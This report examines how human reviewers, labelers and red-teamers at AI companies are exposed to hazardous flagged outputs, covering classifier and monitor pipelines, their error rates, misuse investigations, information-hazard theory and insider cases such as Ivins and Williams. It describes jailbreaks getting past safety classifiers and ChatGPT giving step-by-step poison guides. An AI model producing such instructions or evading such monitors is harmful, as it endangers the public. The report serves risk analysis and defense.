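# Reviewer access to hazardous AI content as an information and insider risk

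## Why people read dangerous AI outputs

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid customers to use them to make biological or chemical weapons or to attack computer systems. Software does most of the enforcement, screening conversations as they happen and blocking some answers before the user sees them. It also marks prompts and outputs, called flagged content, and people read some of these to decide whether a user broke the rules. This report calls these people reviewers, whether the company employs them directly or through a contractor.

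Some flagged content is accurate and dangerous. A reviewer who opens it sees the material that the company wanted to keep from the user, and could remember it, repeat it, store it carelessly or, in the worst case, act on it. This access creates both an information hazard, which is the risk that true information spreads and someone causes harm with it, and an insider risk, which is the chance that a person with authorized access causes harm through that access. In both cases, the harm can be deliberate or accidental. Enforcement requires people to read flagged content, and each additional reader adds to both risks.

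### From a suspicious question to a banned account

Two OpenAI documents from the summer of 2025 cover what happens when someone asks ChatGPT a series of increasingly specific questions about altering a virus. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* is a blog post, and *ChatGPT Agent System Card* is the safety report for a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code on its own.

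The first obstacle is the model, because OpenAI trains it to refuse weapons requests outright and to keep its answers general on dual-use topics, where the same knowledge serves both good and harmful ends. For example, the methods used to make a vaccine can overlap with those used to make a weapon.

Automated checks then run on the user's messages, on the model's calls to outside tools and on its final answer. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, quickly checks whether the text is about biology. If it is, the text goes to the reasoning monitor, a slower AI model that places the answer in one of OpenAI's categories of biological content. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran compares the categories to traffic lights. Red covers direct requests for weapons help with no legitimate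 purpose, yellow covers information that could be dangerous but also has scientific uses, and green covers basic explanations. A filter that withholds disallowed answers, as this system does, is called a blocking classifier.

A block also triggers further automated review, with human review "when needed", a phrase OpenAI did not explain. This review concerns the user's account as much as the answer. Reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, look for users trying to create a biological threat, and OpenAI can suspend or ban those users. It also tries to stop banned users from returning under new accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

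OpenAI tested this last stage before release, during red-teaming, in which authorized people attack a system to find its weaknesses. For two days, OpenAI ran the red-teamers' conversations through its enforcement process and placed every active red-teamer in the queue for high-risk human review. Its user operations staff read the cases and banned the accounts. The exercise showed that the process worked from filter to ban on a small group whose members were all trying to break the rules. Normal traffic is harder to handle because most people who ask about biology have an ordinary reason.

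Anthropic built similar filters around the same time. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers models that might significantly help people with a basic science education obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's blocking classifiers are language models that check inputs and outputs in real time. They have to be quick because a user is waiting, so Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers afterward, mainly to find jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic can remove the blocking classifiers for some customers with a legitimate need, and its staff vet those customers manually.

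Since then, the blocking has widened and the human work behind it has become more investigative. In 2025, Anthropic's biology safeguards mostly targeted information that could help a novice recreate a known weapon. By the time Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it had launched Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, with restrictions on a broad range of dual-use research questions. The broader restrictions presumably also block more legitimate scientists.

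A case from May 2026 shows the newer process from end to end. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for experiments that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The software had stopped every exchange connected with the request, but staff reviewed the case anyway. They noticed that the researchers seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute, and they opened an investigation. It led them to a platform that was covertly supplying AI models to dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected. Staff had to read around the blocked request to find out who was behind it, and they had to keep reading after the bans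 because the operator was back within days.

Referring cases to the police has also become a regular part of the work. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the number that concerned biology or chemistry is unknown.

### What the filters leave undecided

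Intent is the hardest thing to judge from a biology conversation. A user who announces a plan to hurt people is easy to deal with, and Anthropic regards such openness as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated. More capable actors phrase their requests as normal research, and may even believe that description. Most of the thousands of scientists who worked on biological weapons for the Soviet program Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that such cases are "incredibly nuanced" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*). In the chikungunya case, the science alone would have fitted a vaccine project, and the decisive clue was an institutional affiliation.

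Experts can also disagree about which content is hazardous. OpenAI acknowledged that its policy sometimes conflicts with expert assessments because specialists do not fully agree on dual-use technologies. A classifier can apply a rule once someone has set it, but people still have to review the borderline cases.

Filters also produce false positives, which are alarms set off by harmless content. OpenAI published two measures of a filter's errors: recall, the share of targeted content the filter catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

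| Filter | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor, on deliberately hard examples | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

On the hard examples, about 35% of the reasoning monitor's alarms were false, and the monitor missed about 16% of dangerous items. OpenAI chose this balance, accepting more false alarms to catch more dangerous items. These rates do not apply directly to live traffic. Real weapons requests are rarer there, which raises the share of false alarms, but borderline cases are also rarer, which lowers it. Either way, a company that banned an account at every alarm would ban many biologists doing legitimate work.

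Misuse can also be hard to spot because it may be spread over many queries that each look harmless. Both companies expect that an attacker would need a model's help over weeks or months, and Anthropic speaks of dozens of queries. Anthropic investigated a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to request price quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers. Each task could pass for office work, but together they amounted to a scheme to get around European export controls. Software can detect some of these patterns, and OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. If the system is wrong, a more cautious answer does the user little harm. A mistaken ban or police report does much more, which is a reason to have a person check the pattern first.

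Anyone who loses an account may also contest the ban. OpenAI's system card contains no appeals procedure. But to decide fairly whether a ban was a mistake, someone has to reread the disputed conversation, which exposes the same material a second time, ideally to someone other than the first reviewer.

Finally, the filters depend on human readers for their accuracy, so automation shifts some of the reading from reviewing outputs to labeling examples. OpenAI could test the topical classifier with machine-generated labels, since telling biology from other subjects is fairly easy. For the reasoning monitor, it had biology experts label every test example by hand and compare their judgments. OpenAI also mentioned in the blog post that trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and validate its evaluation data.

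### The ChatGPT poison and bioweapon queries

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), Gizmodo's summary, placed the queries in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dated them from that summer onward. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. Some users received step-by-step guides that employees said even high school biology students could follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and the law did not require it to. The company told the Journal that it refers such queries to the police when it considers them a credible real-world danger.

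The employees had to read the instructions to conclude that a student could follow them, since an alarm or a category label would not have been enough. They also needed some idea of what a student knows. Experts on biology and terrorism later read the exchanges too and, according to Pearl, judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

Judging whether an output is accurate is separate from identifying its topic, and it requires expertise. Seven outside experts who tested an unrestricted version of ChatGPT agent found its biology advice close to specialist level on many tasks, but it still contained errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. A reader who separates the correct answers from the faulty ones helps the company judge much better how serious an incident was, but also learns which answers were correct.

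The Journal relied on people familiar with the matter, and Pearl notes that it did not fully explain how OpenAI detected the queries. Outsiders cannot check the high-school comparison. It is also unclear how much danger the answers added, since The Decoder treats it as an open question whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find. The reporting gives stronger evidence that companies need people to read outputs, because a company that blocks fewer answers in advance depends more on reviewing them afterwards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5, the model in question, was already public, and executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers.

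### Who reads what

Enforcement staff are only some of the people exposed. Others meet the same kind of material while they build or test the filters.

- **Investigators** follow an account, or a group of linked accounts, through its history. They see the user's requests and files, the surrounding evidence of identity and purpose, and any answers that got past the filters. On the cyber side, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only the cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment of the attackers' techniques.

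- **Subject experts** get the conversations that other reviewers cannot judge. They read for accuracy and usefulness, so they concentrate on the technical core of an answer. Most of them know much of the field already.

- **Outsourced moderators** work for business-process-outsourcing firms, companies that supply staff to run another company's routine operations. A moderator on a general queue would see single flagged conversations, with less context than an investigator and usually without training in biology. OpenAI did not state whether the user operations team that banned its red-teamers consisted of employees or contractors.

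- **Data labelers** sort examples so that engineers can train and test classifiers. Their share can be worse than a reviewer's. OpenAI's test set for the reasoning monitor included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the biology experts who labeled it were reading material selected because it had beaten the filter.

- **Red-teamers** set out to produce dangerous answers. OpenAI engaged 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who sent in 179 submissions, and 16 of those exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. Through a vendor it also hired contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and asked them to try to extract harmful biological information. Anthropic opened one of its tests to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons: 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question, and four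 of them answered all eight.

The Anthropic figure suggests that testing can expose more people to dangerous answers than enforcement does, and that testers have worked to extract those answers. However, Anthropic found that jailbroken answers were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's, which limits what most participants can have seen.

If a company shrinks any of these groups, part of the reading moves to another. With fewer labelers and red-teamers, the filters make more mistakes. Reviewers then have more false alarms to check, and investigators have to handle the dangerous answers the filters miss, which they see in full.

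## What reviewers can learn from flagged material

The danger a reviewer adds depends on what they can learn from the material. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A chatbot's wrong instructions fall outside this definition because they aren't true, although they could still injure whoever follows them. Because potential spread counts, a stored queue of dangerous answers is a hazard before anyone leaks it. The definition also covers cases where one person learns the information and another uses it.

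Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that is dangerous even without details. For example, a capable team that learns a fission bomb is possible can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent fact or idea that is already public, which helps attackers choose among many possible methods. A single flagged conversation can contain all three hazards. Instructions from the model are data, the user's plan is an idea, and the flag draws attention to both.

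Bostrom did not try to settle how serious such hazards are, but Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) suggested some tests in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Information is highly hazardous only if it lets someone do much more harm than they could with what is already widely available. Where a project needs several pieces of knowledge, each piece matters less while the others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover matters most. The hazard also depends on who has the information, since something a hostile state could use to cause harm may be harmless if known to a would-be terrorist who lacks the means to use it. When the degree of hazard is uncertain, Lewis and colleagues usually advise caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it.

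Keeping hazardous information secret can backfire. In 2013 scientists who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin published their work without its genetic sequence, because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. Withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could develop one. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original findings, including the claim that existing antitoxins did not work. Restricting reviewer access similarly leaves fewer people who could notice that an alarming answer is wrong.

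Reviewing flagged material can intrude on a user's privacy whether or not the content is hazardous. A medical history, for example, is private but useless to an attacker. Material can also be hazardous without being private, as a published paper on a pathogen can be. When Anthropic swept 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so for most of those scientists the sweep raised a privacy concern rather than a weapons concern.

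Distress harms the person reading the material. Bostrom used a separate term, "evocation hazard", for the risk that a vivid presentation triggers unwanted mental states. Moderators who look at violent images run that risk every day, but weapon instructions can be quite dull to read. Counseling may help a distressed moderator, but it does not stop moderators from remembering hazardous information, whether or not it upset them.

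### The argument that review adds little danger

A company could reasonably doubt that its reviewers pose much risk, for three reasons that are each partly true but leave out something about how review works. The user who asked the question already has the answer, so one more reader changes little. Most of what a model can write about weapons is public, since the model learned it from books, papers and websites. Would-be attackers mostly lack skill and materials, which they can't get from reading.

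### What the user already has

If a company stores blocked answers for review, its reviewers see text that the user never saw, so the user does not always already have the output. When an answer did get through, the reviewer is still an additional person who knows it, and may remain at the company after it has banned the user.

The bigger difference is in quantity. Users see only their own conversations, while a reviewer sees a selection from all users' conversations, filtered for signs of danger. Dangerous biology is very rare in chatbot conversations overall but much more common in flagged ones, even allowing for many false alarms, so the filter has already done the searching that an attacker would otherwise have to do.

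Summaries concentrate the material further. Anthropic wrote one for each of the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, and used the analysis to update its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. But anyone with access to the whole collection can also compare the methods of hundreds of attackers, most of whom presumably knew only their own.

How much of a project a reviewer sees depends on their role. An attacker would probably need to ask questions over weeks or months, so a moderator who opens one conversation sees only a fragment of what an investigator finds in the full account history.

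### What is already public

Much flagged content is public or close to it, and some developers do little to hold back the rest. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) test whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones, and they report that some models freely provide high-risk information. SecureBio, the biosecurity organization behind the test, notes in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. A reviewer who wanted such an answer might get it from a public model without using the review queue.

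However, public information can be hard to find and trust. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an internet cluttered with contradictory and misleading material, where an advanced model could guide users to what is reliable. A flagged and checked conversation can also show its reader which information is reliable.

Pointing at public information can be enough to do harm. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, discusses the laboratory assembly of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The scientists published their methods, and media coverage then efficiently spread the hazard by spelling out what those methods made possible. Even a hint about where to look, with no method attached, can be enough. According to Lewis and colleagues, al-Qaeda started its biological program because the United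 States was so worried about bioterrorism.

Experts may not agree on whether something was already known. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that a virus they had modified killed vaccinated mice. Some experts thought the researchers should not have published the result because it might apply to smallpox. Another group at the same institution thought the result could have been predicted. Both may have been right, since a result that virologists could predict may still be new to other people.

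One experiment suggests that finding the right source helps a lot. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The AI users did better on every test except a long-form virology task, where they scored 0.534 on average and the others 0.582. The researchers had given both groups the key paper for that task, and they suspect that AI would otherwise have helped by finding it. This is a guess about a single test, but if it is right, a reviewer who learns which paper matters has already gained something valuable.

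Some flagged material is not public, because users bring their own work. In 2026 a researcher in a country where Anthropic offers no service exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic judged that Claude, in older and weaker versions, had mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. The most sensitive part of the conversations was therefore what the researcher had typed, including data that suggested the group had physical samples of the virus. Another researcher used Claude to write progress reports on redesigned toxins for a national program and told it to keep the toxins' identities vague. When Anthropic published these cases, it withheld the institutions, countries, agents and techniques, many of which its investigators presumably know.

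### Labels, guidelines and training sets

Review also creates new information, because the next reader gets the expert's recorded judgment along with the answer. A reader who sees a category such as OpenAI's "red" learns only that the content counts as dangerous, which is an attention hazard. A label for accuracy also shows which instructions would work. In the ChatGPT poison and bioweapon case, a written record of which answers the experts found accurate would be more dangerous than the unsorted transcripts.

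The same label is very useful for defense. Lewis and colleagues point out that information clarifying an uncertain hazard is very valuable.

Policy guidelines create a similar problem because they have to describe what is dangerous so that reviewers know what to mark. More precise wording makes reviewers' decisions more consistent, but an attacker could also learn more from the guidelines. Bostrom observed that defense planning has the same problem, because the better defenders identify their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

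BioTIER shows how concentrated hazardous topics can be in a labeled set. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. The experts put 249 prompts, or 46%, in the highest tier, for topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss with a model, and 144 are harmless. By comparison, Marshall and colleagues estimate that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of published biomedical articles deals with topics as dangerous as those in the highest tier. Each BioTIER prompt also has tags for its theme, the organism or toxin involved and the asker's apparent skill.

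BioTIER contains questions but no answers, which makes it much less dangerous. It still calls for extra, in-depth vetting before members of the biosecurity community get access to its highest tier. The questions become more useful to an attacker if any model will answer them. A developer's own training or test set can be more hazardous, because it may pair each question with a model's output and an expert's verdict.

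### One transcript, a thousand transcripts and a labeled set

These differences add up. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and an attacker needs a correct answer for every one. Each flagged transcript covers one step. Half of the model's answers are correct, but nothing in the text shows which.

A reviewer who reads a single transcript gets an answer for one step of a process, and that answer may be wrong. The reviewer still lacks the other steps, so the hazard is small unless the transcript covers the hardest one.

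Someone who reads a thousand transcripts has about a hundred answers for each of the ten steps but must choose among them. If the reader picks one answer per step at random, and each pick has a one in two chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 1 in 1,000.

Someone with the labeled set needs only ten entries, provided the entries cover all the steps and the experts judged them correctly. The table shows the chance of getting ten correct answers and how that chance changes if the model is more accurate.

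| Reader | Model right 50% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A thousand transcripts, unlabeled | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |
| Labeled set | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Labels add the most information when the model is unreliable. As models improve, the unlabeled queue becomes almost as informative as the labeled set, so guarding only the labels gives a company less protection.

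Real readers would not choose answers at random. If wrong answers differ from one another, the most common answer is probably right, although counting would mislead readers if the model kept repeating the same mistake. A reader with some training could also discard the obvious errors. The thousand transcripts are therefore more dangerous than they appear in the table. However, even ten correct answers would only give a reader a plan, which they would still have to carry out.

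### Skill and materials

The claim that knowledge is not the bottleneck has good experimental support. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work alone on tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. About half could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, and the rest could use only the internet.

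Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all. But the people with AI tended to get further before they failed, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Most people who could question a model for weeks still failed, so someone who only reads other people's answers is unlikely to do much better alone.

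A later analysis makes the result less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The task began with a choice of materials and method, which required no manual skill. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went to the bench with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

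So about half of these participants had a faulty plan before their manual skills mattered, and the models had often given them incorrect advice. Some would no doubt have failed anyway, but an accuracy label would have corrected this kind of mistake. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors, so the trial probably understates what a novice could do with current answers.

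Studies of work done on paper or at a computer show larger effects, and these have grown with newer models. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, describe two small early studies in which models from 2023 did not significantly improve people's plans for attacks. The comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes one with Claude 3 that also found no significant benefit, and a later one in which Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53 times. In the *In Silico* experiment, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 times compares odds, not accuracy.)

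These trials mostly tested novices, but many people who read flagged biology are not novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed the benefit, but few of their participants had much experience. Specialists already know a lot of what they read. Reviewers between novice and specialist probably have the most to learn, because they can follow answers they could not have worked out themselves.

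Researchers disagree about how long the need for practical skills protects against misuse. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. A pilot by Anthropic fits this view, since all eight participants did surprisingly well on basic laboratory procedures, with or without AI. But in the much larger trial, 94% of participants had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks, so people evidently do not learn to complete a long sequence of steps without help quickly, even if they pick up basic skills quickly.

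The need for materials is a separate obstacle, but it is weakening. Anthropic points to cheaper DNA synthesis and easier access to standard equipment, and Pannu and colleagues point to laboratories that customers can rent and operate remotely.

A lack of skill and materials limits what a reviewer could do alone, but a contractor with no laboratory experience can still copy a file for a group that has a laboratory, trained staff and money. These limits are therefore a good reason to worry less about a curious or angry individual, but they do little to reduce the risk from a leak to an organized buyer.

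### Differences between fields

A biological method that works today will still work in twenty years, and it may become more dangerous if the techniques it relies on get cheaper, as Lewis and colleagues note. A company that closes a former reviewer's account cannot take back what the reviewer remembers. Even a rough memory may become more useful as AI gets better at filling in details. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio have built a test of this ability for software, described in AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). It measures whether AI agents can recreate specialized biological tools from limited public information. If they can, developers gain less protection by withholding the details.

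In chemistry, the routes to many older weapons have been in the open literature for decades. A flagged answer may only repeat published information, and the main obstacles to making these weapons are obtaining the ingredients and surviving the work. This does not apply to new compounds. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes how a drug-discovery AI run in reverse generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Most molecules on such a list would be useless to an attacker, so a chemist's note on which ones were worth making could be more hazardous than the list.

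The claim that knowledge is not the bottleneck is weakest in cybersecurity. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a reviewer who copies a working one needs only a computer to use it. It loses its value once the software's maker has issued a patch and users have installed it. Anthropic has seen criminals race to attack systems after a patch is released but before users install it. A password works only until its owner changes it, but using one takes even less skill. Anthropic found working login details for a Russian government database in requests that the Chinese company DeepSeek had secretly forwarded to Claude. A company can often remove these hazards by warning whoever can fix the flaw or change the password, but it has no such remedy for a biological method.

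Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. A reviewer could do almost nothing with a design, because even with perfect knowledge, only a state or something like one could build the weapon. But US law can restrict nuclear weapons data wherever it originates. This may include text that a private company's model has composed from public sources, in which case an ordinary reviewer may have no right to read it.

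## Insider risk: how authorized access is misused

Insider risk concerns the few people who misuse dangerous knowledge they gain at work. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider threat as the potential for someone to harm an organization through authorized access to it or an understanding of it. The harm can come from malicious, complacent or unintentional acts. The US Commerce Department uses the term "insider risk" for much the same idea. Because CISA counts understanding as well as access, its definition can cover a former reviewer who remembers which requests get past the filters.

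CISA's definition covers harm to the organization, and the Commerce Department's covers harm to the security of the United States. Neither fits AI review perfectly, because a reviewer who passes on a working method for making a toxin may cause the employer no loss, and the victims could be strangers in any country. A company that judged insider risk by its own losses would underestimate it.

### Infiltrators, recruits, the disgruntled and the careless

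NPSA, Britain's protective security authority, used to define an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. That definition excluded honest mistakes. NPSA's training material now includes them, along with bribery and people who try to join an organization to damage it. NPSA warns that accidents can do as much damage as deliberate acts, and that each type of insider calls for a different response.

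Review work suits someone who takes a job to steal information, because companies hire many reviewers, often through other firms, and have to show them sensitive material. But reviewers see only the cases they are assigned and can't ask the model for a missing step, so an infiltrator might wait a long time for anything useful. A hostile state could shorten the wait by having a biologist apply for a specialist role, since specialists get the most technical cases.

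Other insiders join honestly, and someone recruits, bribes or coerces them later. Reviewers are worth approaching because they see content they could sell, and outsiders have already bribed outsourcing staff in other industries to copy customer data. Often, though, the insider approaches the outsider first. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, a US military training document, cites a report on known American spies in which 70% had volunteered. A quarter had experienced a life crisis, and 80% had shown behavior that raised security concerns.

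A disgruntled reviewer already has access and a reason to misuse it. The work can cause grievances because it is repetitive, sometimes upsetting, and often pays less than the engineering it supports. Reviewers may also have grievances about safety. One who believes the company is hiding dangerous failures might go to a journalist, which can serve the public without spreading hazardous information. But if the reviewer attaches the transcripts as proof, the journalist also receives the hazardous instructions in them.

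Careless reviewers mean no harm, but they might paste a dangerous answer into a group chat to get a second opinion, save a file in the wrong folder or fall for a fraudulent email. Some don't know the rule they are breaking, and others have become complacent about following it. Both kinds of lapse are easy to make in review work because reviewers quote, copy and forward so much text, and because people who see alarming content every day may stop finding it alarming.

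Carelessness is probably the most common of these problems in review, but infiltration is probably the most dangerous, because an infiltrator arrives intending to misuse access and may be working for a group that can use the material. These judgments are based on the nature of the work, since there are few incidents to count. The two cases below come from other fields and involve people in trusted positions.

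### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Little research exists on insiders and weapons of mass destruction. In NTI's *Risky Business*, the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten pointed to two reports, from 1990 and 2008, that gave no specific example of an insider threat in the nuclear field, but he considered the 2001 anthrax letters a relevant case.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 10,000 people took antibiotics because they might have been exposed, and a postal center in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

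The FBI and postal inspectors spent seven years investigating the anthrax letters and considered more than 1,000 people as suspects. In 2007 they concluded from genetic tests that the spores came from a flask called RMR-1029 at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for over 20 years, had created and maintained the spores in the flask. After ruling out everyone else with access, the investigators concluded that Ivins had mailed the letters and acted alone.

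The evidence against Ivins was circumstantial but varied. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he did not usually do before or afterward, and he could not give a legitimate reason for it. He was one of very few anthrax researchers in the country who could make such pure spores. His failing vaccine program, which revived after the attacks, gave him a possible motive. He also gave the FBI questionable samples from the flask and repeatedly tried to shift the blame to colleagues. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested this evidence.

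According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the spores in the letters shared genetic features with those in the flask, but the FBI had not fully explored other explanations for the match, such as the same mutations arising independently in another laboratory. The flask was also not the immediate source, because someone would have had to grow more spores from it.

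GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a review by Congress's auditors, also found that the FBI had not rigorously controlled how laboratories took the samples it used for comparison, and had not calculated how uncertain a match was. In 2007, an FBI team had recommended experiments to test whether the mutations might exist outside Ivins's flask, but according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, nobody carried them out.

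Neither review cleared Ivins. The National Academies committee made no finding on anyone's guilt, and the auditors took no position on the FBI's conclusion. In their reply to the committee, the FBI and the Justice Department still described the case as resolved. The doubts weaken the link between the letters and the flask. The case against Ivins depended heavily on that link because the FBI had used it to narrow the list of suspects.

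The findings about Ivins's reliability matter whether or not he sent the letters. After his death, a court-authorized panel of mostly psychiatrists studied his medical records. CBS News' *Panel* reports that its members found he already had a long history of mental illness when the laboratory hired him in 1980. That history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance and kept him away from anthrax if officials had known about it.

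Background investigators could have learned about Ivins's psychiatric history. He left it off his annual medical forms, but he had disclosed the name of a psychiatrist he saw about a year before he was hired and had signed several waivers of his medical privacy. The investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or read her records. In his last months at the laboratory, many colleagues saw his condition worsen but did not report it. That July he threatened to kill coworkers, and the panel believed only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment prevented a mass shooting, as Lawfare reports.

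Most people with a psychiatric history never hurt anyone, and the panel knew in hindsight whose records to read and what the FBI believed Ivins had done. Even so, the Army gave him a security clearance in 2004, three years after the attacks, and let him keep access to the anthrax strain until November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house.

Ivins differed from a typical AI reviewer in having the skill, the equipment and the spores as well as the knowledge. The closest match would be an outside biologist who reviews flagged content part-time and works in a laboratory the rest of the week, and who could therefore do more with a dangerous answer than most reviewers.

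Investigators also suspected an innocent man, Steven Hatfill, another former researcher at the Army laboratory. He had once had almost unrestricted access to the same strain of anthrax, and the FBI's interest in him became widely known in 2002. Investigators excluded him when they established that he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. An AI company that let every reviewer open every case would likewise have many suspects after a leak and no easy way to clear them.

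### Peter Williams and the stolen exploits

Trenchant, part of the US defense contractor L3Harris, finds unknown flaws in software, builds tools to exploit them, and sells the tools to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Lawfare. He then joined a company that later became part of Trenchant, and eventually became Trenchant's general manager.

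From about 2022 to 2025, Williams used his access to Trenchant's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes how he sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises itself as a supplier to the Russian government. He signed contracts that included further payments for supporting the tools after the sale.

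The agreements would have paid Williams around $4 million, and he reportedly received $1.3 million. He also earned more than $2.25 million from his job over the same period, according to the cybersecurity publication Zero Day. Prosecutors said he wanted a better lifestyle, while his lawyer and family described depression and money troubles.

In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had obtained some of its tools. The company opened an internal investigation and had Williams oversee it. He said nothing when the company fired one of his subordinates over the leak, and he kept stealing and selling exploits even while he was meeting FBI agents to discuss their own investigation.

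Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He later had to pay Trenchant and L3Harris another $10 million in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on his own estimate of what two of the tools were worth.

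The harm to other people is less clear. The US attorney said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, and prosecutors thought buyers had probably used them against many victims. His lawyer replied that the tools were commercial products, that prosecutors could not show he knew or intended that the Russian government would get them, and that he had sold only those he thought least likely to cause harm. Even if he was sincere, he could not control what the broker's customers did with them. A reviewer who leaked a supposedly harmless transcript would also be unable to control how others used it.

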